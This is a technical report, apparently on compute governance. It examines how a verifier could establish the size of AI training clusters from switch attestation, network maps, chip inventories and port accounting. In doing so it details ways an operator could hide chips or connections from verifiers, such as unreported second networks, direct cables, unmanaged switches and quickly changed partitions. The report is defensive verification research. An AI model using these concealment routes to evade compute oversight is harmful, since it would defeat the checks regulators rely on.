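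The switch measures its software as it starts, and a verifier requests a quote and a log of the individual measurements. The measurements can cover code, security-related settings and credentials such as public keys. But RFC 9683 excludes connectivity and geographic location. It also leaves continuous checks of running software for later work, so a verifier learns what the switch started with but not what an administrator or intruder changed afterward.

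Fedorkow and colleagues suggest how the procedure could support claims about connections. Evidence that a switch started genuine software gives a verifier more reason to believe other information from that switch, including information it attests by other means. RFC 9683 already uses the identity key to secure the verifier's connection to the switch. If the verifier also requested the switch's list of neighbors over that connection, it would know which switch sent the list and what software that switch had started. This may be the closest that existing switches can come to a signed topology. However, someone could have altered the software after it started, and the neighbors could have announced false names for themselves.

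OpenConfig, a group of network operators that develops common interfaces for managing equipment, has turned the same ideas into a service. Its *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* (2023) starts with enrollment, in which the switch's owner checks the manufacturer's certificates and issues new ones for the same keys. The owner can then attest its switches without depending on the manufacturer. To do so, it sends each switch a random number, receives a quote and compares the register values with ones the manufacturer computed in advance. The Ethernet switch maker Arista supports the service, as Mahabaleshwar (2026) announced in April.

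The design suits an owner who wants to detect intruders, but it needs a change if the owner is the one being inspected. An owner who issues their own certificates could certify a key held outside any TPM and sign anything with it. An outside verifier would have to require the manufacturer's original certificate.

OpenConfig's advice on what to attest also works against including the topology. It asks for measurements of things that would alter the device's "fundamental boot posture" if changed, which includes the operating system but not the cables. It discourages attesting settings that are specific to one device or that may change after a restart, partly because the manufacturer couldn't compute the expected values in advance. It does say the design could be extended to device-specific measurements if manufacturers supplied instructions for calculating them.

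InfiniBand switches provide less evidence than the NVLink switch trays. NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2025), from the NVLink switch manual, lists both SPDM and TPM attestation, while *Attestation* (2026), from the InfiniBand switch manual, lists only the TPM. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, one register on the InfiniBand switches covers the startup firmware, another covers the boot loaders and kernel, and a third covers the secure boot policy. All three concern the processor that manages the switch. The InfiniBand manual lists no measurement of the firmware on the chip that forwards the data, and NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists no InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chip among the devices that can attest over SPDM.

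Some switches can't provide even this much:

- An Ethernet or InfiniBand switch without a TPM or an equivalent chip can't follow RFC 9683. On a large switch with two control cards, OpenConfig expects each card to have its own TPM.
- An unmanaged switch has no management software to answer a verifier's request. InfiniBand networks can use such switches because the subnet manager can run on another machine.
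- Among the NVSwitches inside eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA's attestation software supports the LS10 chip used with H100s. NVIDIA's *GPU and Switch Attestation* also requires a special mode called protected PCIe, in which one user has all the GPUs in the server.

A TPM doesn't guarantee that a switch is genuine either. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves a TPM from a genuine switch into a counterfeit one, a verifier may be unable to tell them apart. They are concerned about theft and recommend that the owner physically protect the switch. That protection doesn't stop an operator that wants to deceive the verifier, because the operator already owns the TPM.

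### Who controls the routes on a B300 server

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the gap between attesting devices and attesting a fabric. It examines what someone renting part of an eight-GPU B300 server could verify about that server. With H100s, a cloud provider had to give one tenant the whole group of GPUs and treat the NVLink network as private to that tenant. Tenants can share a B300 server, which the provider's fabric manager divides into confidential partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. All the partitions use the same two NVSwitch chips.

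The partitions worked as intended in most of the tests Yin and Wang could run. Two GPUs in one partition exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and when two tenants used the server at the same time, each saw only its own two GPUs. A tenant could verify its virtual machine, the GPUs' confidential mode and their attestation reports. It could also check the health and topology of the NVLink connections visible from inside the virtual machine.

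The tenant couldn't verify the fabric manager's program, its configuration or the routing tables it had written to the NVSwitches. These determine where the tenant's data can go, and the tenant had to trust the provider for all of them. Yin and Wang had the server for a limited time, ran most performance tests once and couldn't test computation on a partition of all eight GPUs. These limits do little to weaken their conclusion about attestation, because it concerns which evidence the platform makes available.

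A verifier who wants to know the size of a cluster is in a similar position to the tenant, since the operator runs the fabric manager in both cases. But the verifier's task is harder, because a tenant mainly needs to know about its own partition, while the verifier needs to know what lies outside it, and a tenant with two GPUs could see nothing of the other six.

Partitions can also change quickly. Activating or deactivating one took 10 to 20 seconds, so an operator could show a verifier eight separate GPUs and join them into one group a few minutes later. Even an honest operator's fabric manager can have incorrect information about the fabric. The eight-GPU test failed because the manager's information was out of date.

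### What a signed topology report would need

Yin and Wang propose running the fabric manager in a virtual machine that can attest to its own software, and signing the routing state. They would eventually add TDISP, an industry protocol that lets a virtual machine check a device before trusting it. TDISP protects the path between a virtual machine and a device, so the first two steps matter more for measuring a cluster.

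Attesting the fabric manager would let the verifier check which program writes the routing tables. An approved program could, for example, limit connections to an agreed number of chips. The attestation has to include the manager's configuration, because that determines how large a partition the program builds. The switches would also have to reject tables from any other manager. Otherwise the operator could keep the approved program running for attestation while using a second one to control the switches.

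A verifier could also obtain the topology from the switches themselves, which would provide a check on the manager. Each switch's signed report would need to contain:

- the switch's identity and the measurements of its software
- every port, including the empty ones, with the state and speed of its link
- the identity of the device at the other end of each link
- the forwarding tables
- the verifier's random number.

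The neighbor's identity is the hardest item to make reliable. If a switch copies the name that a neighbor announces, its signature confirms only that it received that name. The neighbor would have to prove its identity with its own key. RFC 9683 outlines a way for two network devices to do this by challenging each other directly. It suggests that existing Ethernet protocols could carry the messages but leaves the details to others, and it doesn't describe an equivalent for NVLink or InfiniBand.

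Existing TPMs could probably provide the signature. The attestation key signs only quotes, so it can't sign a list of ports directly, but the switch's software could hash the list, extend a register with the hash and send the list along with the next quote. The verifier would then repeat the calculation and compare the results. Registers are available for this, and OpenConfig's table sets one aside for applications. Manufacturers would need to write new software. Because a TPM can confirm which values its register received but not whether they were true, the verifier would also need assurance that an administrator couldn't extend the register with a false list.

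The random number in the quote proves that the TPM signed the register after the verifier's request, but the list behind the register may be hours old. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't connect the time of an event with the time when the device attests to it. For the list to be fresh, the software would have to read its ports again for each request.

Even a fresh report describes only one moment. An operator who knows that requests arrive at noon can connect two clusters at one o'clock and separate them the next morning. To detect this, the switch's software would have to extend the register with a description of every link or route change and send the verifier a new quote each time. Because each register value depends on all the earlier ones, the operator couldn't later delete the entry for the connection without causing a mismatch. Restarting the switch would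 clear the register, but TPM 2.0 quotes include a counter that would reveal the restart.

The verifier can check the final value only if it has every entry in the log. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore suggest keeping rare, important events such as configuration changes in a different register from routine measurements. They also refer to a separate proposal for devices to send updates as their registers change, without waiting for a request.

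The amount of data would be manageable. In the network for 131,072 GPUs that Araujo and colleagues describe, each of the 6,144 switches has 512 ports. If every link failed and recovered once a year, each switch would sign 1,024 changes a year, about three a day, and all the switches together would sign about 6.3 million, or one every five seconds. Links in a real cluster might fail much more often, but even a hundred times as many changes would require only 20 signatures per second across the whole network. Route changes would add to this, especially if the fabric manager adjusted many tables after each failure.

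### Newer racks

NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to its GB200 and GB300 racks, extends confidential computing to the full rack. This protects more than the B300 server does, but it doesn't necessarily include a signed record of the rack's connections. The program for CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, included a June talk by NVIDIA on attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as one trusted system, which the talk's summary described as a challenge.

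The rack's NVLink 6 switch chip can attest, and NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists all 51 entries in the chip's report. They include hashes of the firmware and its configuration, version numbers, a hash of the hardware configuration, the status of debugging permissions and the device's identifiers. Another 32 are reserved for purposes that NVIDIA doesn't specify and currently contain a fixed value. No entry covers the chip's neighbors, the state of its ports or its routing tables.

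NVIDIA may have a way to attest the rack's routes that it hasn't described publicly. Until it or another manufacturer documents one, a verifier who wants to know a cluster's topology has to start with the data that switches and fabric managers collect for their operators, and most of that data has no hardware-backed signature.

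## How the size of a cluster is read from its switches

Operators already map their fabrics because they need a map to route traffic and find misplaced cables. A program collects a list of direct neighbors from each switch and combines the lists into a map. A verifier could do the same with signed lists. This would produce a count of network cards, and the verifier would need other records to convert it into a count of AI chips.

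### Mapping an InfiniBand network

On an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager makes the map. When it starts, the devices have no addresses and the switches have no forwarding tables, so ordinary packets can't reach their destinations. The manager instead uses directed-route packets, which O'Reilly's *Packet Routing During Discovery* describes. Each one contains its own route, as a list of the ports through which successive switches should send it. Discovery goes like this:

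1. The manager queries the nearest switch. The reply includes the device's type, number of ports and unique identifiers, according to a presentation by Mellanox (2013), the InfiniBand equipment maker that NVIDIA later bought.
2. The manager sends a query through each active port of that switch. If it finds another switch, it does the same there.
3. Queries can reach one device by several paths. The identifiers show that it is a single device, and the paths show how it connects to the others, as Maglione-Mathey, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging InfiniBand Controller to Configure Deadlock-Free Routing Engines for Dragonflies*, explain.
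4. Once it has found every device, the manager assigns short local addresses, calculates routes and writes them to the switches' forwarding tables.

OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, checks the network for changes every 10 seconds by default, according to Debian's *opensm(8)*. It also saves a file with the identifiers at both ends of every link, which is close to what a verifier wants. By default, it shuts down if it discovers two devices with the same identifier, so an operator who gave two cards the same identifier to make them look like one would have to change that setting first.

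One manager covers one subnet, which can hold at most 49,151 endpoints, according to *High-Performance Routing with Multipathing and Path Diversity in Ethernet and HPC Networks* (2020). A cluster of 131,072 GPUs, each with its own single-port card, would need at least three subnets, and a map of one subnet would show at most three eighths of the GPUs. According to NVIDIA, OpenSM maps only one fabric even if the manager's computer has ports on several. The verifier therefore needs a map of every subnet and should treat a router on any map as a sign that another subnet exists.

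The Linux tool ibnetdiscover prints such maps in readable form. The sample in its manual page, *ibnetdiscover(8)*, shows a network with two switches. Their port lists have nine entries for seven cables, because the two cables between the switches appear in both lists. The other five cables lead to four network cards, one of which connects to the same switch through two ports. A verifier who counted each of those five cables as a separate card would overcount the cards by 25 percent.

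### Mapping an Ethernet network

Ethernet switches learn about their neighbors through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). According to the standard (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017), the protocol's purpose is to fill databases of physical topology. Each device announces its name and port number through every port, by default every 30 seconds, according to Aviz Networks' *Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP)*. The device at the other end stores the announcement in a table, and a central controller collects the tables.

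NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* describes one such controller, which compares the tables from every switch at a site with the operator's cabling plan. If a neighbor sends no usable announcement, the controller looks for the neighbor's hardware address among those the switch has learned from traffic on that port. The software separately lists any switch it couldn't check, so nobody mistakes a missing report for a clean one. NVIDIA warns that an active link doesn't prove the cable leads to the intended device.

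This software is meant for honest operators. It reports an unplanned connection only if the device at the other end announces itself, and the operator can tag a port to make the software ignore it. A verifier would need a list of every active port, including any missing from the plan.

OpenNMS's *Link Layer Discovery*, the documentation for a network monitoring program, notes that Linux and Windows servers don't run LLDP by default. OpenNMS draws a link only if both ends report it, so a server without LLDP doesn't appear on its LLDP map. This avoids false links, but a verifier should keep every link that either end reports and investigate those that only one end reports.

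Learned addresses are a poor substitute for announcements. According to the survey *Ethernet Topology Discovery* (2009), Gobjuka and Breitbart proved that reconstructing an Ethernet network from incomplete address tables is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Deciding whether the tables fit only one network is comparably hard, so a verifier could produce a map that matches all the data but is still wrong.

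LLDP announcements are unsigned, and a device can announce any name. In a 2021 Cisco patent application, *Network Enclave Attestation for Network and Compute Devices*, Ward, Rodgers and colleagues propose using MACsec as evidence instead. MACsec encrypts the link between two neighbors with keys that both must have. A manager would check these encrypted links and the devices' software measurements, then tell an outside party whether the network was trustworthy. To measure the cluster's size, the outside party would also need the list of links.

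Servers can also help test the map. In OpenAI's and Microsoft's MRC clusters, a program on every server sends test packets to nearby switches and back, and together these programs test every link once a millisecond. Araujo and colleagues trust the tests more than the switches' own status data, because they have seen switches stop forwarding packets while their links still appeared to be up. But the program runs only on servers where the operator has installed it.

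### From lists of neighbors to a number of chips

Suppose that manufacturers made switches that could sign complete lists of their neighbors. A verifier could then calculate the size of a cluster as follows:

1. **Collect the lists.** Send every known switch a fresh random number and check the signature on its reply. If a list names an unfamiliar switch, query that switch too, and continue until no new names appear. Record every switch that doesn't reply.
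2. **Join them into a graph.** Draw each device as a point and each cable as a line. Keep only one copy of a cable that appears in two lists.
3. **Merge duplicates.** Combine all the ports of each network card, then all the cards of each server, across every plane.
4. **Apply any bandwidth threshold.** Add up the bandwidth of all the paths between two servers, and disregard the connection if the total is too low.
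5. **Find the connected parts.** Start with any server and mark every other server that data can reach from it, directly or through others. These form one cluster. Repeat with an unmarked server until none remain.
6. **Count the network cards** in each cluster, keeping cards for storage and management separate.
7. **Convert cards to servers and chips**, using an inventory of what each server contains.

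The threshold has to apply to each GPU's total bandwidth, not to single cables. The revoked US order counted machines connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. In the eight-plane MRC design, each cable carries exactly 100 gigabits per second, but each GPU has 800 in total. A verifier who tested each cable separately would exclude all of them and find no cluster.

NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* describes clusters of 4 to 128 servers, each with eight B300 GPUs and eight network cards for traffic between GPUs. Each card has two 400-gigabit ports, one for each of two planes. To illustrate the merging step, suppose an operator installs four servers and uses one leaf switch per plane, leaf A and leaf B. With so few servers, neither plane needs a spine.

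Leaf A and leaf B each list 32 neighboring ports. No cable runs between the leaves, so before merging, the graph is two separate networks of 32 ports each. The identifiers show that the same 32 cards appear in both lists. Merging the ports of each card joins the two networks into one, with 32 cards in four servers. The inventory gives eight GPUs per server, or 32 GPUs in total.

Other ways of counting give different answers:

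| What the verifier counts | Count | Assumption | GPUs inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports in use on both leaves | 64 | One GPU per port | 64 |
| Cards on both leaves | 32 | Each card is an eight-GPU server | 256 |
| All cards, including those for storage | 36 | One GPU per card | 36 |
| Cards on both leaves | 32 | One GPU per card | 32 |
| Servers | 4 | Eight GPUs per server | 32 |

The four extra cards carry storage and external traffic. Each server has one, with two 400-gigabit ports. Larger systems have the same complication. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists separate compute, storage and management networks for its DGX B300 clusters, so one server can appear on several network maps.

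The number of switch ports per GPU varies between designs, so no fixed ratio converts a port count into a GPU count. In NVIDIA's design for 4,608 GPUs in DGX B300 servers, 4,608 cables run from servers to leaf switches, so counting one GPU per server-facing port gives the right number. In the two-plane version of Cisco's design for GB300 racks, each 72-GPU rack uses 144 ports, so the same method gives twice the actual number.

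Even after merging the ports of each card, a verifier can still underestimate a cluster's size. In the network that DeepSeek used to train V3, each of a server's eight cards connects to a different plane. Until the verifier learns which cards share a server, a full cluster of 16,384 GPUs looks like eight separate clusters of 2,048. OpenSM can recognize a server's cards by a text description that contains the server's name and the card's number, but an operator can change that text, so the verifier would need evidence from the servers themselves.

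The final chip count also depends on the server inventory. If each server in the example contained 16 GPUs, with two sharing each card, the leaves would produce the same lists for 64 GPUs as they do for 32. The lists also wouldn't show whether the GPUs were B300s or an older model, which matters under a limit stated in H100-equivalents. The verifier would have to get this information from purchase records, reports signed by the GPUs or an inspection.

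The scale-up network can also connect servers. NVIDIA's *NetQ Topology Provider* describes software that combines a map of the switches with a list of the servers in each NVLink domain. If the software can't get the NVLink list, it logs a warning and returns only the switch map. That may be acceptable for scheduling jobs, but a verifier would have to treat the map as incomplete.

### Four meanings of cluster size

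The 32 GPUs in the example are those that can physically reach each other through the cables. This is the only common meaning of "cluster size" that a verifier can read directly from the switches, and even then the verifier needs the inventory to convert cards to chips. Without a bandwidth threshold, this definition may count a whole data center as one cluster, because storage and management networks connect almost every machine in it.

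Cluster size may also mean the number of chips allowed to communicate. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager can divide the network into partitions, and on Ethernet, operators can create virtual networks. If the operator puts the fourth server in its own partition, only 24 of the 32 GPUs can exchange data. Switches and the fabric manager can report these settings, but the operator can change them without recabling. NVIDIA says administrators can add or remove members of a partition without restarting the subnet manager. According to Debian, OpenSM lets every port communicate with every other if it can't find its partition file. Partitions therefore show only what the operator currently allows, so a verifier who wants to know what the operator could do should count all 32 GPUs.

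A third quantity is the number of chips with enough bandwidth between them to train one model. The verifier can calculate bandwidth from the map and the link speeds, but how much is enough depends on the training method. Suppose two groups of chips train a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange their full gradients at every step, using two bytes per parameter. Each group has to send 200 gigabytes, which takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 64 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the threshold in the draft treaty. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, the faster link can carry the data while the chips compute, but the slower one would leave them waiting most of the time. A developer could compress the gradients or exchange them less often, and O'Gara and colleagues expect improvements in such methods to make low-bandwidth links more useful for training.

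The number of chips in a single training job can be much smaller than any of these. Araujo and colleagues describe a job on 50,000 GPUs during which a faulty part on a leaf switch interrupted the links to four servers, only three of which were working on the job. The operator's scheduling software records which servers belong to which job, but a map of the cables doesn't show this. A verifier without access to the scheduler would have to infer which servers belong to a job from network traffic. A job can also be larger than a cluster if it runs on several at once.

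To check compliance with a limit on capability, a verifier needs to know how many reachable chips have enough bandwidth. Checking a company's statement about how much computation it used to train a model requires the size of the job. The map gives only an upper limit for the part of the job on that network.

### What a chip inventory proves

If the verifier attests the chips instead, 32 valid reports prove that 32 genuine GPUs exist. Each GPU's unique identifier prevents the operator from counting it twice, and the reports give each GPU's model, so the verifier doesn't need to convert anything.

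The reports don't prove that the list is complete, since the operator could leave out another 32 GPUs in the same room. They also don't show whether the four servers share a pair of leaf switches or are in different cities. The optional NVLink fields could show which GPUs share a scale-up network, but not how one server or rack connects to the next.

Neighbor lists are better at revealing omissions because they can be checked against each other. If an operator omits a spine switch, it still appears on the list of every leaf switch connected to it. To hide the spine, the operator would have to falsify all those lists or disconnect the cables. This check works only within a connected network. If the operator omits a separate cluster and all its switches, they won't appear on any of the remaining lists. Some connections also bypass the attesting switches.

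Tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit proposes, could show that an operator bought 64 GPUs but reported only 32. The verifier would still need to find out whether the unreported 32 were in storage, in another cluster or connected to the reported 32.

### Links between buildings and shared clouds

A long-distance link appears on the map as a port that leads to a router or optical equipment. The verifier should follow the link and calculate two sizes, one for each building alone and one for all the connected buildings together. The US order covered single data centers, so it would have used the first size, while the draft treaty could require the second.

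Operators already route traffic this way. Araujo and colleagues say they use an extended version of their addressing scheme to forward data between clusters. NVIDIA's software for combining maps can merge several sites, but only those the user's account can access. If an operator gives a verifier access to only two of three sites, the verifier gets a map of those two and may see nothing of the third except an unexplained link. O'Gara and colleagues add that the sites may be in different countries, where the verifier may have no authority to request the missing lists.

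In a shared cloud, one network serves many customers. A customer who rents eight GPUs on a network of 100,000 is physically connected to all of them but has permission to use only eight, so that customer should not be treated as the operator of a huge cluster. The provider could combine the GPUs, so it should supply the map and the partition settings. The verifier would then need rental records to see which customers use which servers. A customer who rents from three providers could combine chips from all of them, and no single provider's map would show the total.

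### Replaced parts and outdated maps

Hardware failures often change the map. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, nearly eight a day, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026). Network switches and cables caused 35 of them. Not every interruption leads to a hardware replacement, but a verifier has to expect new identifiers regularly.

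When a technician replaces a network card, the old identifier disappears and a new one appears on the same port, so the verifier has to remove the old card from the count. If technicians replaced 5 percent of a cluster's 100,000 cards in a year, a verifier who counted every identifier seen that year would get 105,000. Servers that are off for repair cause an undercount, because they don't appear among the active links. ibnetdiscover can compare a new map with a saved one and list the changes, so a verifier can ask about each missing or unfamiliar device.

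Existing tools collect data often enough to keep up with these changes. OpenSM checks every 10 seconds, LLDP sends announcements every 30 seconds, and NVIDIA's cable-checking software for InfiniBand reports every 10 minutes and whenever a link changes state.

How often the verifier needs a new map depends on how quickly an operator could break the rule. At half their peak rate, 2,000 H100s take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the proposed ceiling for a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take less than six hours. With a weekly map, the verifier might catch the smaller cluster but could easily miss the larger one. Even mapping every five hours would be enough only if the operator couldn't predict when the readings would happen or the switches kept a signed log of every change.

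Some clusters change their connections as part of normal operation. Google's TPU v4 system connects 4,096 chips using 48 optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another and can give each job its own arrangement of chips. Yoshizawa reports that the whole change takes seconds. A map made during one job may therefore be wrong for the next. For a rule about capability, the verifier could avoid this problem by counting all the chips that the optical switches can connect, whatever their arrangement.

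## Connections that attested switches do not see

A map built from signed neighbor lists includes a link only if at least one end connects to an attesting switch. Chips can exchange data without appearing on the map, over cables that don't connect to a switch or through switches outside the attested fabric. Some of these connections are built into a product, such as the links inside a TPU pod, while others would exist only if an operator added them.

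A direct-attach cable is a short copper cable with fixed connectors. Despite its name, operators often use it to connect servers to a leaf switch in or near the same rack. The leaf detects this link and lists the server's network card like any other neighbor. If the operator instead runs a direct-attach cable or an optical fiber between two servers' network cards, no switch can list the connection. The verifier therefore has to know what is at each end of a cable, whatever its type.

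One such cable joins only two servers, but servers with several ports can form larger groups. Amir, Krebs and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACOS* that standard 800-gigabit network cards can act as eight independent 100-gigabit ports. With eight ports per GPU, up to 57 GPUs can be linked so that data can get from any GPU to any other in at most two steps. Allowing four steps raises the number to more than 1,100. Even 57 H100s would be more than three times the draft treaty's limit.

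### Pods without packet switches

Google builds its largest scale-up networks without packet switches. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t, the company's current chip for large training runs, which comes in pods of 9,600. The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links to its two neighbors in each of three directions and the last chip in every row links back to the first. Each chip has six links and each link joins two chips, so the pod has 9,600 × 6 ÷ 2 = 28,800 links. Data for a distant chip travels through the chips in between, which forward it as switches do in other systems.

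The TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for running models, has a different layout. Four chips share a board, copper cables join eight boards into a group, and optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups, or 1,152 chips. In a pod of 1,024 chips, data can reach any chip in at most seven steps, compared with 16 in a torus.

Both designs are current. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips of the same generation. Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centers, so a verifier could encounter them outside Google's buildings.

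Amazon Web Services (AWS) has moved toward switches. Its Trainium2 chips link directly to each other in a torus of 16 or 64, according to the analysts at SemiAnalysis. The current generation, Trainium3, comes in systems of 64 or 144 chips that exchange data through switch chips called NeuronSwitches, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*. Trainium4, which AWS plans to release in the second half of 2027, will have up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up network, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

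Huawei combines direct links with switches. *UB-Mesh* (2025) presents a network built from full meshes, groups in which every member is linked to every other. The design favors direct links between chips but still needs small switches inside each pod and larger ones at the level of whole pods. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds 64 chips per cabinet and can connect up to 8,192, according to 陶's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026). Electrical links join the chips within a cabinet, and optical circuit switches join the cabinets. The Atlas 950 is fairly new, but by September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems of this general kind with the older Ascend 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

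### What scale-out switches can report about a pod

Two other networks connect the racks of a TPU 8t pod to the rest of the data center. Google's Virgo network can join more than 134,000 of these chips into a larger cluster, and its Jupiter network provides access to storage and other services. If Virgo's leaf switches could attest to their neighbors, they would list the network ports of every attached rack, and a verifier with an inventory of the racks could work out the number of chips.

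The lists would not show how the chips inside the pod connect to each other. A pod with all 9,600 chips in one torus could have the same Virgo connections as a pod that the operator had divided into ten separate parts. A pod could also train a model without any connection to Virgo, and Virgo's switches would then have nothing to report.

nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, raises the same problem for taps, devices that copy network traffic for a verifier. If the taps are only on the scale-out network, a developer could complete an entire frontier training run inside one TPU pod without sending any of the chips' traffic past a tap. Attesting the scale-out switches has the same limitation, since those switches carry the same traffic.

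A single pod is large enough for this to matter. Gupta and Mugazambi report a peak rate of 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the TPU 8t with 4-bit numbers, so a pod of 9,600 has a theoretical maximum of about 1.2 × 10²⁰, which exceeds the computing threshold in the revoked US order. With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs about half as fast. A pod that achieved half of its 8-bit peak would perform 10²⁴ operations, the proposed ceiling for a training run, in about nine hours and reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than four days.

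Scale-out switches also reveal little about pods that do have switches inside. Each chip in a Trainium3 system can send 2,048 gibibytes per second over the scale-up network, but its share of the scale-out bandwidth is only 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, almost 90 times less. nacicankaya expects that as scale-up networks grow, more kinds of traffic will stay entirely within racks. A verifier could ask the manufacturer to make Trainium3's NeuronSwitches attest to their connections, but a torus has no such switches, so the evidence has to come from the chips, their host computers or any optical switches between the racks.

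### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch redirects light without reading the data, so it doesn't send its name to its neighbors or record their addresses. If it sits between two attesting packet switches, each of them lists the other as a direct neighbor, so the verifier's map shows the right connection but omits the optical switch. In a TPU pod, neither end of the light path is a packet switch, so the entire link is missing from the map.

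These optical switches could still be an efficient source of evidence. Jouppi and Swing (2023) describe the TPU v4 pod, which has 64 racks and 48 optical switches. Each rack is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, with copper links inside and optical links leading out. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, so each rack has 96 optical links. The pod has 6,144 in total, or 128 per switch.

There are about 85 chips for every optical switch, a better ratio than in any of the packet-switched designs discussed so far. If the 48 switches could sign a record of which ports they had joined, the verifier would know how all the racks were connected. But an optical switch can't identify the device at the far end of a fiber. Someone would have to check which rack each fiber came from and confirm that the rack really held 64 chips.

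Other optical designs would not have this advantage. Amir and colleagues propose connecting GPUs through large numbers of very small optical switches, with no packet switches. Each fiber leaving a GPU's network card goes to a small switch, which the GPU resets several times during a training step. A verifier would need a record from every one of these switches, and each record would change constantly. The design has so far run only in simulations of up to about 32,000 GPUs. 智东西 reports that AWS also showed a box that rearranges fibers without using any electricity at its December 2026 conference. The box can't sign anything, so an inspector would have to trace the fibers through it.

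### Storage and management networks

Storage and management networks are another route between chips. Some operators physically separate the networks for computation, storage and management, while others run two of them through shared switches. nacicankaya advises placing at least one tap on every route the verifier cares about. Separate networks make this easier because there are fewer routes to cover and a cable's position shows what it is for.

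If two clusters have separate compute fabrics but share a storage network with 400-gigabit ports, a verifier who attests only the compute fabrics will wrongly conclude that the clusters are unconnected. The obvious remedy is to attest the storage and management switches as well.

### Three meanings of "unmanaged"

People use "unmanaged" for three situations that have very different consequences for a verifier.

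Some InfiniBand switches have no management processor of their own. The subnet manager discovers and configures these unmanaged switches like any others. An attesting switch connected to one would list it by its identifier, and the subnet manager's map would show the unmanaged switch's other links, but the verifier would have no signature for them. A 64-port unmanaged switch with one cable to an attesting switch could have up to 63 other devices attached, and many more could be connected through them if some are also switches. An inspector could follow the cable from the attesting switch, count the cables in the unmanaged switch's other ports and compare the result with the operator's map.

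Simple Ethernet switches without management software don't send LLDP announcements identifying themselves. If an operator plugs one into an attesting switch, the attesting switch has an active port with no named neighbor and may learn several hardware addresses through it. This pattern suggests another switch, although a server running several virtual machines can also produce it. Some simple switches forward their neighbors' LLDP announcements, so the attesting switch may instead list two or three neighbors on a port with only one cable. A verifier should treat any of these signs as a connection of unknown size. An inspector who followed the cable would find a switch missing from the inventory, with cables to other machines. But if the simple switch connects only to servers, the attesting switches have no link to it and can't report it.

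The operator may also have a complete second network, with its own switches and its own fabric manager. These switches might be perfectly capable of attesting, but the verifier doesn't know to ask them. How much the known switches reveal depends on how the servers connect to the second network:

- If the servers use additional network cards, the known switches' lists are complete and look normal.
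- If the servers use some ports on their existing cards, the known switches list fewer ports for each server than it should have.

An inspector might notice the extra cards, the second set of switches, or cables that don't match the plan. How easy these are to notice depends on what the network is for. An operator would need 96 64-port switches and about 4,100 cables to give 2,048 GPUs a second full-speed network, and that much equipment would be difficult to overlook. But a single switch or a few cables might be enough to join two clusters that already have their own fabrics.

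A second network isn't suspicious in itself, since a cluster with eight planes has eight separate networks for traffic between GPUs. If the verifier receives maps of only seven, it still sees every server and counts the chips correctly. Omitting a network is dangerous when that network connects groups of servers that appear separate in the maps the verifier has.

### Counting every port

Port accounting is a way to look for connections that the switches can't list. The verifier lists every network port on the servers and tries to match each one with an entry on an attesting switch's list. The operator then has to show that any unmatched port is unused or show where its cable goes.

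Suppose an operator has 32 of the eight-GPU B300 servers described earlier. Each server's nine network cards together have eight ports on plane A, eight on plane B and two for storage and external traffic. That makes 18 fast ports per server and 576 in total. A full check would also include the slower management ports.

| Network | Ports on the servers | Ports on the switches' lists | Unmatched |
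|---|---|---|---|
| Plane A | 256 | 240 | 16 |
| Plane B | 256 | 234 | 22 |
| Storage and external | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Total | 576 | 534 | 42 |

The operator says that two servers are off for repair, which would account for 36 of the unmatched ports, 16 on each plane and four on the storage network. An inspector confirms that both servers are switched off. The other six ports are all on plane B. The inspector finds that four are faulty and have no cables in them. The last two have working cables that lead to another room.

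Together, those two ports can carry 800 gigabits per second, enough to move the 200 gigabytes of gradients from the earlier training example in 2 seconds, well within the 10 seconds of computation in each step. If the ports connect to another 32 servers, the operator has a cluster of 512 GPUs instead of 256. The verifier could therefore account for 574 of the 576 ports, or 99.7 percent, and still miss half the cluster.

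Port accounting therefore has to be almost perfect, which is difficult at scale. In the eight-plane networks that Wang and colleagues compare, the 65,536 network cards have 524,288 ports. If 1 percent of those ports were out of service on a given day, the verifier would have to explain more than 5,200 of them.

Patterns would help explain most of the inactive ports. A server that is off for repair disappears from every plane at once, while a failed leaf switch removes one plane's port from each of many servers. The verifier could check these explanations against repair records and send inspectors only to the ports that fit neither pattern. Operators might tolerate this if they already keep accurate cable records, but the verifier would need to repeat the process whenever the cabling changed.

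The method also depends on the first column of the table being correct. If a server contains a network card that isn't in the inventory, the verifier won't look for its ports, and every number in the table can still match.

### Inspecting cables

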